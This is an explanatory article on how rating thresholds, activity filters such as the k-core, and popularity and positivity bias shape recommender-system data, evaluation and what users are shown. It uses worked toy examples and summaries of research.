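# Bias and Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems: How Rating Thresholds and Activity Filters Shape What Users Are Shown

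## How recommender systems learn from user activity

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for one person from a large catalogue, such as the films on a streaming service, the products in a shop or the posts in a social feed. Most such systems work from records of what people have already watched, bought or rated. The most widely studied method is collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's choices from other people's choices. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, trace the name to Tapestry, a prototype email filter that Xerox PARC built in 1992. Tapestry used other users' opinions of messages to filter them. Two years later, GroupLens automated the idea for online news. It found a set of like-minded "neighbours" for each reader and recommended the items that those neighbours had rated highly.

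Collaborative filtering doesn't need information about the items themselves, so the same algorithm works for films and for lawnmowers. But for users or items with few activity records, it has almost no basis for recommendations.

### Predicting one person's choice from other people's

Castells and Jannach illustrate the task with a small table of scores from five users (u1 to u5) for five items (i1 to i5). Each column below holds one user's scores, and a blank means the user has not rated the item. The system has to predict how u1 would rate i4 and i5.

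| | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | u5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i1 | 3 | | | 4 | 3 |
| i2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | | |
| i3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| i4 | ? | | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| i5 | ? | 5 | | 3 | |

The nearest-neighbour method compares u1's column with every other column, gives each pair of users a similarity, and then averages the neighbours' scores, with more weight on the more similar users:

predicted score(u, i) = Σ sim(u, v) · r(v, i) / Σ |sim(u, v)|

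Here r(v, i) is the score that neighbour v gave item i, and both sums run over the neighbours who rated that item. A common choice of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two columns, with blanks counted as zero. By this measure, u1's similarity to u2, u3, u4 and u5 is 0.61, 0.67, 0.58 and 0.66. Item i4 got scores of 1, 2 and 2, for a weighted average of 1.6. Item i5 got a 5 and a 3, for a weighted average of 4.0, so the system recommends i5. The method is crude, since it makes u3 the closest neighbour of u1 although the two strongly disagree about i2, and the winning prediction is based on only two ratings.

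Few services now depend on star ratings. Most log implicit feedback, meaning views, clicks and purchases. The table then holds a 1 where a user did one of these things and a blank everywhere else. A purchase does not prove that the buyer liked the product. The blanks are even harder to interpret. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* that a blank may mean that the item did not interest the user or that the user never knew it existed.

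### The user–item graph

The same table can be drawn as a network, the user–item graph, which links each user to the items they interacted with or liked. *General Debiasing for Graph-based Collaborative Filtering via Adversarial Graph Dropout* (2024) frames recommendation as predicting which missing links in this graph should exist.

The degree of a user or item is the number of links it has. A user's degree measures activity, and an item's degree measures popularity. *On the Impact of Graph Neural Networks in Recommender Systems* (2025) equates low-degree items with niche products. The table above has 16 links. Item i3 has degree 5 because everyone rated it, and i5 has degree 2.

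A node with no links is isolated, and ordinary data cleaning can quickly produce such nodes. Suppose a researcher counts only ratings of 4 or 5 as likes and deletes every other link. Four of the 16 links remain: u1–i2, u2–i2, u2–i5 and u4–i1. Users u3 and u5 and items i3 and i4 now have no links, although i3 was the most-used item in the table.

An isolated node matters because of how most models store what they learn. Matrix factorisation, the standard method from the mid-2000s onwards, represents each user u by a short list of numbers p_u and each item i by another list q_i. Such a list is an embedding. The predicted score is the dot product q_i · p_u: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Training adjusts all the numbers to make the following sum as small as possible:

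Σ (r(u, i) − q_i · p_u)² + λ(‖p‖ + ‖q‖)

The first part is the squared error over the recorded user–item pairs. The second is a penalty, with strength λ, that keeps the numbers small and so discourages the model from memorising noise. An item without links never appears in the first part. No user's behaviour pulls its embedding in any direction, the penalty shrinks the embedding towards zero, and the item ends up with a score near zero for everybody. (Some versions also count blanks as weak evidence of dislike, which pushes the item down more directly.)

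When nobody has yet used a newly added item, designers can describe it through its text, sound, images or category. These content features generalise to new items, but they do not directly encode the behavioural patterns that make collaborative filtering effective (*Bridging the Semantic-Collaborative Gap*, 2026).

### From recorded activity to a displayed list

Engineers clean the records of user activity and train the model on them. When a user opens the app, the system selects candidate items, ranks them and displays the top few. It then records what the user does, and the new records go into the next round of training, which creates a feedback loop.

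Recommender systems use candidate selection because catalogues are large and scoring items carefully takes a lot of computation. *TGR* (2026), a paper on industrial recommenders, describes the standard design of the past decade as a cascade of retrieval, pre-ranking, ranking and reranking. Each stage passes on fewer items than it received, and later stages cannot recover an item that an earlier one dropped.

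The cut from candidates to displayed items is steep. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists how many candidates some recent systems generate per request: 1,000 or 1,500 in two systems at the shopping platform Taobao, 512 at the video platform Kuaishou and 100 at Pinterest. Users see about ten items when a model's output goes straight to them. The listed systems are generative recommenders, language models that produce a code for the next item, and they have begun to replace parts of the cascade. Most still pass their candidates to a separate ranker. Kuaishou's OneRec can work without one, but it raised time spent in the app by 0.54% when a second model chose among its candidates, compared with 0.01% when users saw its own top results.

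The social network X gave a rare public view of the whole sequence when it released the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). According to the documentation for the May update (X, 2026), the feed draws candidates from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from posts elsewhere on the network whose embeddings lie close to the user's. After removing ineligible posts, the system predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost, click on, block or report each remaining one. A post's score is the weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights for blocking and reporting. The system then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly and shows the highest-scoring posts first.

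Recommender systems distribute exposure, which is how often an item is shown to users, whether or not they choose it. People can only click on items they come across, so a record of clicks is partly a record of earlier exposure.

### Popularity bias and how to measure it

In most catalogues, a small fraction of the items accounts for most of the activity, and the many others form the long tail. There is no standard cutoff between the two. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2024) found studies that counted the top 20% of items as popular, others that used the top 10%, and at least one that used 1%. Part of the imbalance exists regardless of algorithms, because some products are better, cheaper or more heavily advertised, and some songs appeal to more people.

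Popularity bias is the tendency of a recommender to show popular items more than users' own tastes would warrant. Researchers do not agree on the term. Klimashevskaia and colleagues reviewed 123 papers and found that some used it for recommending popular items out of proportion to their popularity, some for any emphasis on popular items, and a few for the skew in the data itself. They propose using the term only where the focus on popular items reduces the system's value or harms somebody. This seems reasonable, because popular items are often good recommendations. In one experiment they review, 382 people used a simulated hotel-booking site. In the low season, when every hotel had rooms, a plain list of the most popular hotels gave the highest average satisfaction. In the high season, when the favourites were already full, a hybrid method did better. A definition based on tastes is also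 hard to apply, because researchers rarely observe tastes directly and have to infer them from behaviour that past exposure has already shaped.

Two measures describe how widely a system spreads its recommendations. Catalogue coverage is the number of different items recommended to at least one user, divided by the number of items in the catalogue. It counts an item shown once the same as an item shown a million times, so researchers often add the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. Sort the n items from least to most used, and let x_i be the use of the item in position i:

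G = 2·Σ(i·x_i)/(n·Σx_i) − (n+1)/n

G is 0 when all items get equal use, and nearly 1 when one item in a large catalogue gets all of it. The five items in the table above have degrees 2, 3, 3, 3 and 5. Multiplying each degree by its position and adding the results gives 2 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 25 = 54. The degrees sum to 16, so G = 108/80 − 6/5 = 0.15.

Deleting the scores below 4, as before, changes the degrees to 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2 and raises G to 0.50. If the researcher then drops the two isolated items, the degrees are 1, 1 and 2 and G falls back to 0.17. Five items are far too few to show how large such changes are in real data, but a Gini coefficient means little unless the reader knows which items it includes. The reader also needs to know what x_i counts, because the same formula applies to the use of items in a dataset and to their exposure in recommendations.

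### Filter bubbles

The activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" around 2010 and popularised it in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. A filter bubble is a narrowing of what one person is shown, caused by personalisation based on their past behaviour. It can occur with or without popularity bias, which concerns the items that are shown most across the whole audience, and popularity bias can also occur without a filter bubble.

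Popularity bias and filter bubbles can each occur without the other. For example, a news service might have 1,000 stories, ten on each of 100 subjects, and 100 readers who each have a different favourite subject. If it shows every reader the same ten most-read stories, each on a different subject, coverage is 1% and the Gini coefficient of exposure is 0.99. That is extreme popularity bias, but every reader sees ten subjects. If the service instead infers each reader's favourite subject from past clicks and shows only the ten stories on it, every story reaches exactly one reader. Coverage is then 100% and the Gini coefficient is 0, but each reader sees only one subject.

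Coverage and the Gini coefficient therefore cannot detect a filter bubble. Detecting one requires a measure of variety within one person's list, such as the average dissimilarity between pairs of its items. Castells and Jannach treat this variety separately from the spread of recommendations across all users. A service could improve its coverage by steering people into separate niches. Filter bubbles and concentration on popular items can also occur together, as when a feed shows each reader only the biggest stories on one subject.

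### Measuring accuracy

Researchers usually judge accuracy by offline evaluation, that is, on recorded data instead of on live users. They train the model on most of the records, commonly 80% or more, hide the rest, and check whether the hidden items turn up in the recommendations. A standard score is nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten positions. Each relevant item in the list earns credit that shrinks with its position k:

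DCG@10 = Σ rel_k / log₂(k + 1), for k = 1 to 10

In the simplest version, rel_k is 1 if the item in position k is relevant and 0 otherwise. Dividing DCG@10 by the DCG@10 of the best possible ordering gives nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a user has two hidden items and the system ranks them first and fourth. DCG@10 is then 1 + 0.43 = 1.43, compared with 1 + 0.63 = 1.63 if they were ranked first and second, so nDCG@10 is 0.88. It would be 0.36 if they were ranked ninth and tenth. Researchers then average nDCG@10 over users.

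nDCG@10 ignores everything below tenth place, so it can rise while the longer list of recommendations gets worse. Chen, Yang and colleagues found this when they gave a generative recommender extra training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for proposing the user's recorded next item. On a dataset of office products, nDCG@10 rose from 11.59% to 12.55%, but the share of users whose next item was anywhere in the top 500 fell from 52.84% to 47.69%. That drop would matter a good deal if the model's job were to supply candidates.

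Offline tests also tend to favour popular items. With a random split, the items with the most training records also have the most hidden records, so a system that recommends them to everyone gets many hits. In live experiments, a service randomly gives some users a new version and compares their behaviour with that of other users, which avoids judging a system on old records alone. These experiments typically take weeks and expose real customers to untested software. Castells and Jannach report that the results of live experiments often correlate weakly, if at all, with offline scores.

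### Filtering a dataset and filtering inside a service

Filtering a research dataset has different consequences from filtering inside a working service. MovieLens, a set of film ratings used in much of the research, includes only users and items with a minimum number of interactions. Many researchers remove more of the less active users or rarely used items before testing, at thresholds that vary from paper to paper, and Klimashevskaia and colleagues observe that papers do not always document these steps in detail. This filtering changes the measured performance of the algorithms, and therefore what researchers believe about them, but it does not change anyone's film recommendations. In online shops, a large share of users and products may have only one or a few recorded interactions, so the real distribution may be more skewed than the one in the test data.

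A filter inside a service can directly change what people see. X's feed drops posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that come from accounts the user has blocked or muted. None of the 12 filters in its documentation requires a minimum number of likes or views. A service can also filter its training records, in which case an item may stay in the catalogue but the model learns nothing about who might want it. Dataset filters can affect what users see too, though more slowly, when engineers use offline tests to choose which algorithms to try on live traffic.

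## Rating thresholds: turning scores into likes

Many of the standard research datasets, MovieLens among them, consist of star ratings. Many of the models that researchers test on them were built for clicks and purchases, where a link either exists or does not. To use such a model on star ratings, a researcher picks a rating threshold, the lowest score that counts as a like, and deletes every link below it. The usual name for this step is binarisation. If r(u, i) is user u's score for item i and δ is the threshold, the links that survive are

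{(u, i) : r(u, i) ≥ δ}

and each of them gets the value 1, whatever the score was. The conversion also suits the way researchers now define the task. Most want a model to put the right ten films in a list, and few care whether it predicts 3.7 or 3.9 stars for one of them.

*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) reviews how 517 papers prepared their data. Binarisation made up 14.9% of the recorded steps, behind only the removal of low-activity users and rarely used items. The real figure is uncertain because 202 of the papers either left out their preparation steps or pointed to earlier work. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025), a critique of how the field evaluates its algorithms, reports that thresholds also differ between software packages and publications, and that authors rarely disclose or justify their choice.

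### Where to draw the line

On a five-star scale, the most common cut-off is probably 4. *When Newer is Not Better* (2023), a comparison of older and newer algorithms, calls it the "general consensus". But *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) uses 3 for both Amazon reviews and a MovieLens dataset with ten million ratings.

Two papers can both report a threshold of 3.5 and train on different data, depending on whether they keep scores of exactly 3.5. *A Hybrid Variational Autoencoder for Collaborative Filtering* (2018) keeps only scores above 3.5. Because its MovieLens data come in half-star steps, this is the same as keeping scores of 4 or higher. Elliot, an open-source toolkit for testing recommenders, also keeps scores equal to the threshold, so the same setting would include scores of 3.5.

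The threshold can also depend on the data. Elliot's documentation page *Prefiltering Data* describes two such options, the global mean (the average of all ratings in the dataset) and each user's own mean. In both cases, the software keeps ratings equal to or above the mean and deletes the rest.

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Six users, A to F, have rated some of six films, P to U:

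| | P | Q | R | S | T | U | Own mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 3 | | | | 4.00 |
| B | 4 | 5 | | 4 | | | 4.33 |
| C | 5 | 4 | | | 3 | | 4.00 |
| D | 3 | | 3 | 3 | | | 3.00 |
| E | 4 | | | | | 5 | 4.50 |
| F | | 4 | | 2 | 5 | | 3.67 |

The scores of the 17 links add up to 66, so the global mean is 3.88. Since all the scores are whole numbers, thresholds of 3.5, 3.88 and 4 give the same result here.

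| Threshold | Links kept | Isolated nodes | Gini of the six films |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | none | 0.26 |
| 3 | 16 | none | 0.27 |
| 3.5, 4 or the global mean | 11 | user D, film R | 0.44 |
| Each user's own mean | 11 | none | 0.32 |

A cut-off of 4 removes six links, and three of them belong to D, who gave every film a 3. D now has no links. Neither does film R, which got a 3 from both A and D. The degrees of films P to U change from 5, 4, 2, 3, 2 and 1 to 4, 4, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the Gini coefficient rises from 0.26 to 0.44. This counts R as a film with zero likes. Without R, the coefficient is 0.33. (Researchers usually go on to remove isolated nodes with an activity filter.)

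Using each user's own mean as the threshold also keeps 11 links, but not the same 11. All three of D's ratings survive because each equals D's mean, while B loses two ratings of 4 and E loses one. Every user now has at least one link, but the new links aren't clearly better evidence of taste. D gave three films the same score, which shows no preference among them, yet the graph now contains three likes from D. The problem is worse for a user with a single rating, because that rating always equals the user's mean and counts as a like even if it is one star.

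### What the threshold deletes

In the original table, A had seen film R and rated it as middling, and had not rated film U. A cut-off of 4 leaves both entries blank, so no model can distinguish them. Ratings below the threshold "become unobserved", as Mancino and colleagues put it, rather than being recorded as dislikes.

A blank in purchase data could mean that the user disliked the item or didn't know about it, and nobody can tell which. Star ratings often settle the question, but the researcher discards the low ones when turning scores into likes. As a result, a film the user disliked can become a candidate for recommendation again. F gave S two stars, but a model trained on the remaining links may well recommend S to F, because F and B both like Q and B also likes S.

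Some researchers keep the low scores. *A Hybrid Variational Autoencoder for Collaborative Filtering* deliberately puts low-rated and unseen films together in class 0, and describes this as an elegant way of handling the unseen ones. *When Newer is Not Better* treats everything below 4 as negative. *Benefiting from Negative yet Informative Feedback by Contrasting Opposing Sequential Patterns* (2025) sets the threshold at each dataset's median rating and uses the ratings on the low side as a separate negative signal. This last approach distinguishes films a user disliked from films the user was never shown, but it requires a more complicated model.

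Rating cut-offs and activity filters can remove a large share of a dataset. MovieLens-1M has 1,000,209 ratings from 6,040 users for 3,706 films. *Flow Matching for Collaborative Filtering* (2025) applied a cut-off of 4, then dropped users and films with fewer than five interactions, which left 574,376 ratings, 6,034 users and 3,126 films. For MovieLens-20M, the same two steps cut the ratings from 20.0 million to 10.0 million and the films from 27,278 to 13,681, but removed only about 1% of the users. The published totals don't separate the two steps, and many of the missing films probably had few ratings to begin with.

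### Harsh and lenient raters

A fixed cut-off treats a 4 from every user as equally positive. In a set of restaurant reviews, *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) looked at users who had rated at least five restaurants. A quarter of them averaged below 3.38, and another quarter averaged above 4.33. The lenient group gave mostly five-star ratings. The harsh group spread its ratings almost evenly over the scale, which implies that a cut-off of 4 would delete roughly three in five of its ratings and very few of the lenient group's. The harsh raters would then appear to have little activity, although they may have been as active as the others.

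The manual for *recommenderlab*, another research toolkit, gives a toy dataset where this happens (Hahsler, 2022). It has 19 ratings from five users. A cut-off of 4 keeps seven ratings and leaves two users with none. One of the two had given scores of 2, 2 and 3, and the other 2 and 1. The standard remedy is to centre the ratings by subtracting each user's mean from that user's scores. After centring, both users have one item rated above their own average. Centring the ratings and then cutting at zero is equivalent to setting the threshold at each user's own mean.

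A threshold based on a user's mean rating works only if the mean reflects how strict that user is. It is unreliable when the user has rated few items. Restaurant users who had rated fewer than five places gave mostly five-star scores, with a second large peak at one star, and an average of two or three such scores is a poor measure of a person's standards. A high average can also mean that the person chooses restaurants well.

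In *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025) use a simplified model to work out how much it would help to know each user's true threshold. Each of n items has a true quality between 0 and 1, and all users agree on the order. Each user has a private threshold, lower for more lenient users, and likes every item whose quality exceeds it. The first user's answers split the items into a liked and a disliked group, and every later user can split one existing group in two. Two items remain tied until a user's threshold falls between their qualities.

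The platform cannot pick out that person in advance, and this makes ratings expensive. Villemaud and colleagues prove that a near-perfect ranking needs a number of users that grows with n². If people could instead say which of two items is better, about n log n comparisons would be enough. When the thresholds have the same distribution as the item qualities, and there are m users, with m much larger than n, the possible error is about

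2n² / m

With 1,000 items and 10,000 users, two rankings that both fit all the ratings can differ by up to about 200 places in total. Reducing that maximum to 2 takes a million users. Sorting the same items by comparing them in pairs takes roughly 10,000 questions. A perfect ranking from ratings needs infinitely many users on average, because some items may be almost equal in quality. The possible difference between rankings also grows when many items fall in a quality range where few users have thresholds, as would happen if nearly everyone were lenient and most items were good.

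Villemaud and colleagues expect the problem to be harder with real users, who disagree about quality and rate inconsistently. Their result assumes a single agreed order, which limits its relevance to personalised recommendation, where the aim is to capture those disagreements. In their model, a scale with k levels gives each user k − 1 thresholds, and the number of users needed falls by that factor. Binarising five-star ratings into likes leaves one threshold instead of four, so the same ranking requires four times as many users.

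In *A Theory of Likes*, Benkert and Schmutzler (2024) present an economic model in which a product's appeal is part objective quality and part personal taste. They find that extremely strict and extremely lenient binary rating systems convey only quality, while less extreme ones also convey taste. Conveying only quality is best for consumers if the population has no general leaning towards one product. But collaborative filtering needs information about taste, so a very high or very low cut-off seems a poor choice for it. They also find that a sales-maximising platform will often favour leniency, even where this is worse for consumers.

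### Ratings are not a random sample of opinions

The discussion so far has taken the ratings as given. But what people watch depends on what they expect to like, and what they then rate depends on what they liked.

The clearest evidence comes from August and September 2006, when Marlin, Zemel and colleagues asked users of LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s internet radio service, to rate ten songs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) compares these scores with the ones the same people had given to songs from that pool in everyday use. Among the 5,400 users in the main comparison, scores of 4 and 5 were many times rarer for the random songs. In the full group of 35,786 participants, about 1,700 ratings were for songs that the person had rated both in the study and before it, and the two scores agreed well. The random songs evidently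 scored lower because people were hearing songs they would not have chosen, not because they had become harsher.

The users also reported how often they rate a song, depending on what they think of it. These are the shares who answered "very often":

| Opinion of the song | Rate it very often |
|---|---|
| Hate | 77.6% |
| Don't like | 64.2% |
| Neutral | 36.5% |
| Like | 72.6% |
| Love | 93.9% |

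Researchers call the tendency to rate what one likes positivity bias. The table supports it, since people rate what they love more often than what they hate, but the largest gap is between strong opinions and indifference. Ratings from a related Yahoo! release fit this pattern. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) reports that one star is the most frequent score for songs that users picked themselves, followed by five stars. People are therefore least likely to record the middle scores, which a cut-off has to sort into likes and non-likes.

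Selective rating is a problem for the mean-based thresholds too. Someone who rates only their favourite films has a high mean, so a threshold at that mean excludes films they liked a good deal. The global mean also includes only the ratings that people chose to enter.

Marlin and colleagues do not treat the gap between the two sets of scores as conclusive by itself. LaunchCast let users steer what it played, so some of the gap comes from what people heard and some from what they chose to rate. Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2024), in *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias*, make a similar point about skewed data in general. They define bias through the propensity, the probability that user u rates item i at all. The propensity may depend on the score the user would give, on which item it is, or on both. A long tail does not reveal which. If people rate mainly what they like, and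 only a few items are widely liked, then those few will collect most of the ratings even though nobody was drawn to them because they were popular. In the other direction, if people rate mainly popular items and these happen to be better, high scores will be over-represented. Estimating how far scores affect the propensity takes a sample of ratings for randomly chosen items, like the LaunchCast one, and few services have collected one. (Methods that reweight ratings to correct for selection depend on these estimates.)

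### When high ratings go to popular items

Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, studied both factors operating together. They used ratings of books (Goodreads), films (MovieLens), local businesses (Google) and restaurants (Yelp), and in all four datasets high scores were concentrated on popular items.

If popular items get better scores, a cut-off deletes a larger share of unpopular items' links, making the graph more unequal than the ratings were. In the six-user example, P and Q keep eight of their nine links at a cut-off of 4, while the other four films keep three of eight. With a threshold, positivity bias can also affect algorithms that use binary data, because the rating values decide which links exist. Mansoury and colleagues left these algorithms out on the grounds that they ignore rating values and so cannot be affected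 by the bias, which is true if every rating becomes a link.

A simulation tested how high ratings affect recommendations. It changed the highest ratings of the most popular items, from the top 1% up to the top 50%, to the lowest, for example from 5 to 1 in MovieLens. The number of ratings per item stayed the same. A matrix factorisation model trained on the altered data recommended a wider range of items, including more from the long tail, and spread exposure more evenly. Its accuracy fell. Popular items therefore owe part of their exposure to their high scores, not just to their number of ratings. But the intervention is crude because it replaces real high ratings with false low ones, and any working model should then recommend those items less.

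Their proposed remedy is milder. It replaces each score by its percentile among the scores for the same item:

percentile = 100 × position / (number of ratings + 1)

The position comes from sorting the item's scores in ascending order, with tied scores all taking the last position among them. Film P has scores of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, so a 5 becomes 83, a 4 becomes 50 and a 3 becomes 17. Five stars for a film that everyone loves now count for less than before. When items have few ratings, the method can place a lower score above a higher one. Both of R's 3s become 67, while U's only 5 becomes 50. Such reversals are less of a concern in three of the four datasets, which contained only items with at least 10 or 20 ratings.

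Across six algorithms, percentiles made exposure more equal in nearly every test, and in several cases accuracy rose as well. With one algorithm on the Google data, equality of exposure (one minus the Gini coefficient) rose by 18.16% and nDCG fell by 1.22%. With a nearest-neighbour method on MovieLens, equality rose by 76.18%, but nDCG fell by 7.61%, a loss that the paper calls negligible but that is hard to see that way. Exposure can also remain very unequal after a large percentage gain. In one MovieLens test with an additional reranking step, equality was 0.006 with the original ratings and 0.05 with percentiles, which is still a Gini coefficient of 0.95. The percentile run scored higher even though it reranked a much shorter list.

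### Which cut-off gives the more trustworthy test?

In evaluation, a threshold also determines which of the hidden ratings count as hits. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) tested whether the choice of threshold affects how faithfully offline results reflect what users want. They ranked the same models twice, once using an ordinary offline test on incomplete records (the sparse ranking) and once using much fuller judgements from a smaller group of users (the dense ranking). If the ordinary test is valid, the two rankings should agree.

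For films, the sparse data were the 32 million ratings in MovieLens-32M, split by date. The dense data came from 51 active MovieLens users, who said how interested they were in watching each film in a pool recommended by several algorithms. The comparison covered 97 model configurations. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.29 means that the two tests rank about 64% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

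Parajuli and colleagues also varied the candidate set, meaning the films that a model had to rank for each user. It contained either all unseen films, 1,000 films drawn uniformly at random, or 1,000 drawn with a higher chance for popular ones. The table gives τ for sparse lists of 100 films, against dense rankings based on how well each model placed films that users were "very interested" in:

| Candidate films | Cut-off | Dense top 10 | Dense top 100 |
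|---|---|---|---|
| All unseen | 3 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| All unseen | 4 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 1,000, uniform | 3 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 1,000, uniform | 4 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 1,000, popularity-weighted | 3 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 1,000, popularity-weighted | 4 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

A cut-off of 3 does better when the candidates are all films or a uniform sample. When candidates are weighted by popularity, a cut-off of 4 does better for the top 100 and in most of the other comparisons that Parajuli and colleagues ran. The exception is the top 10, which they consider the most practically meaningful target, where 3 is slightly ahead. All these differences are small. For example, the 95% intervals for 0.18 (0.01 to 0.33) and 0.22 (0.07 to 0.36) overlap.

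Nobody has tested why the candidate set should matter. One plausible explanation is that a uniform sample consists mostly of obscure films, so a model scores well if it can predict what a user is likely to watch, and a rating of 3 is good evidence of that. With popular films, the user might easily have watched any of them, so the model has the harder task of separating films the user liked from those they only watched, and a stricter cut-off may be more informative.

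The choice between thresholds of 3 and 4 seems minor compared with how far the best model's rank fell between tests. A form of matrix factorisation trained on the full star ratings did best on the dense film judgements, but came only 40th in the sparse test that agreed best with the dense top 10. A researcher who relied on the ordinary sparse test would therefore have discarded it. Models trained on binarised data held their positions more consistently.

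KuaiRec is a dataset of short videos from Kuaishou, and its dense part records how long 1,411 users watched nearly every one of 3,327 videos. Every sparse design gave a negative τ on this dataset, so the models that looked better in the ordinary test tended to be worse in the dense one. The threshold had the largest effect here. In one typical comparison, τ was −0.24 when only videos that a user had watched for at least twice their length counted as hits, and −0.47 when the cut-off was 85% of the length. Parajuli and colleagues suggest that treating watch time as a rating and splitting the data without regard to time may have contributed to the negative values, but they did not isolate either cause.

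## Activity filters: removing isolated nodes, rare items and low-activity users

A cut-off of 4 left the six-user example with 11 likes, none of them from user D or for film R. An activity filter then removes users or items with fewer than a set number of interactions. The mildest filter removes only isolated nodes such as D and R, so the model loses no training data. Most filters also remove users and items with a few interactions.

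One reason for these filters is that a user with a single like cannot appear in both the training data and the test data. *Leveraging Code-Mixed Product Metadata and User Feedback for Personalized Recommendation* (2026), a test of recommenders on data from the online shop Daraz, excludes users with fewer than three interactions so that every remaining user has at least one each for training, tuning and testing. The other common reason is that a few records are weak evidence. *Learning Cross-Domain Media Similarity from Amazon Reviews* (2026) drops items with fewer than ten reviews because they would add too much statistical noise.

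### The k-core

A filter with a minimum of k links runs into a difficulty: removing an item also removes its links, which can push a user below k, and removing that user can push another item below k. The k-core is what remains once this cascade has run its course. The procedure is:

1. Count the links of every user and item.
2. Remove every user and item with fewer than k links, together with those links.
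3. Count again, and repeat step 2 until every remaining user and item has at least k links.

In the six-user example, A and C like films P and Q. B likes P, Q and S, E likes P and U, and F likes Q and T. With k = 2, the procedure runs as follows:

| Round | Removed | Users left | Films left | Likes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| 1 | user D; films R, S, T and U | 5 | 2 | 8 |
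| 2 | users E and F | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | nothing | 3 | 2 | 6 |

E and F each had two likes at the start, enough to pass the filter. They are removed because one of each user's two likes was for a film that nobody else liked. Those films were also their favourites. E gave U five stars, and F gave T five stars. In the remaining graph, A, B and C all like both P and Q. This graph is as dense as possible but useless for recommendation, because it has no new film to recommend to any of them.

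The order of removal does not change the final result. *The Role of Cores in Recommender Benchmarking for Social Bookmarking Systems* (Doerfel, Jäschke and Stumme, 2016) proves this for a broad class of filters, building on work on graph cores that goes back to 1983. For the user–item graph, the proof has two steps.

The k-core of a graph is its largest subgraph in which every node has at least k links, and there is only one. If two subgraphs meet this condition, their union does too, because every node keeps at least the links it had. The union of all the subgraphs that meet the condition therefore also meets it and contains all the others.

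Second, the procedure always ends at that subgraph. Suppose it removed some members of the core, and consider the first one removed. The rest of the core was still in place, so this node had at least k links and could not have been removed. The procedure therefore keeps the whole core. Whatever is left at the end also meets the condition, so it contains nothing outside the core.

The proof depends on the fact that deleting other nodes can lower a node's link count but never raise it. The proof also holds when users and items have different minimums. The Daraz test used minimums of 10 for users and 3 for items, and repeated the filter until nothing more dropped out.

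Cores are nested, so raising k never adds users or items, and it can remove all of them. In the example, the 3-core is empty because only B has three likes, and B loses one of them when S is removed. Filtering can also leave too little of a real dataset to use. Arabzadeh, in *Optimal Dataset Size for Recommender Systems* (2025), applied two-sided filters to seven datasets. All seven were usable with a minimum of 10, but only four were usable with a minimum of 30.

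Doerfel and colleagues also describe a more lenient rule, which keeps a link if either the user or the item is active enough. In their example with 18 links, a minimum of 3 removes one link under this rule and nine under the usual one. In the six-user example with k = 2, the lenient rule would keep all 11 likes, including those for S, T and U. However, it leaves a sparser graph, which researchers are usually trying to avoid.

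### Single passes and one-sided filters

Many filters called "k-core" stop early or check only one side of the graph. The table compares the possible results for the six-user example, again with a minimum of 2, and leaves out isolated nodes.

| Filter | Users | Films | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users only | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Films only | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| One pass, users then films | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| One pass, films then users | 3 | 2 | 6 |
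| Full 2-core | 3 | 2 | 6 |

If users are filtered first, E and F pass the check, but each loses a like when the unpopular films are removed, and neither is checked again. The data then contain two users with one like each, although the paper would report a minimum of two. If films are filtered first, a single pass reaches the 2-core, but only because the example is so small.

Schnabel (2022), in *Where Do We Go From Here?*, measured how much filter order matters in real data. He applied one user filter and one item filter, both with a minimum of 5, to three raw datasets, then reversed the order. For rough comparison, the last two columns show the size of each dataset's 5-core in his later experiments, which contains only high ratings.

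| Dataset | Difference in users | Difference in items | Users in 5-core | Items in 5-core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookCrossing | 4,873 | 3,542 | 13,854 | 34,609 |
| Amazon | 22,147 | 60,335 | 124,895 | 44,843 |
| Yelp | 3,525 | 33,275 | 227,847 | 90,941 |

For Amazon, switching whether users or items are filtered first changes the number of items kept by more than the total number of items in the full core. Schnabel does not say which order kept more. In general, whichever group is filtered first should keep more of its members, because they are checked against the complete data, while the second group has already lost links by the time it is filtered. Schnabel recommends the full core because it is unique, so two researchers using the same data and the same k will get the same result.

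Checking users and items separately doesn't solve the problem either. In the example with 18 links, Doerfel and colleagues require three links per user and two per item. If a researcher checks users and items against the full data and keeps whatever passes, one user ends up with two links and one item with one, both of which the core removes.

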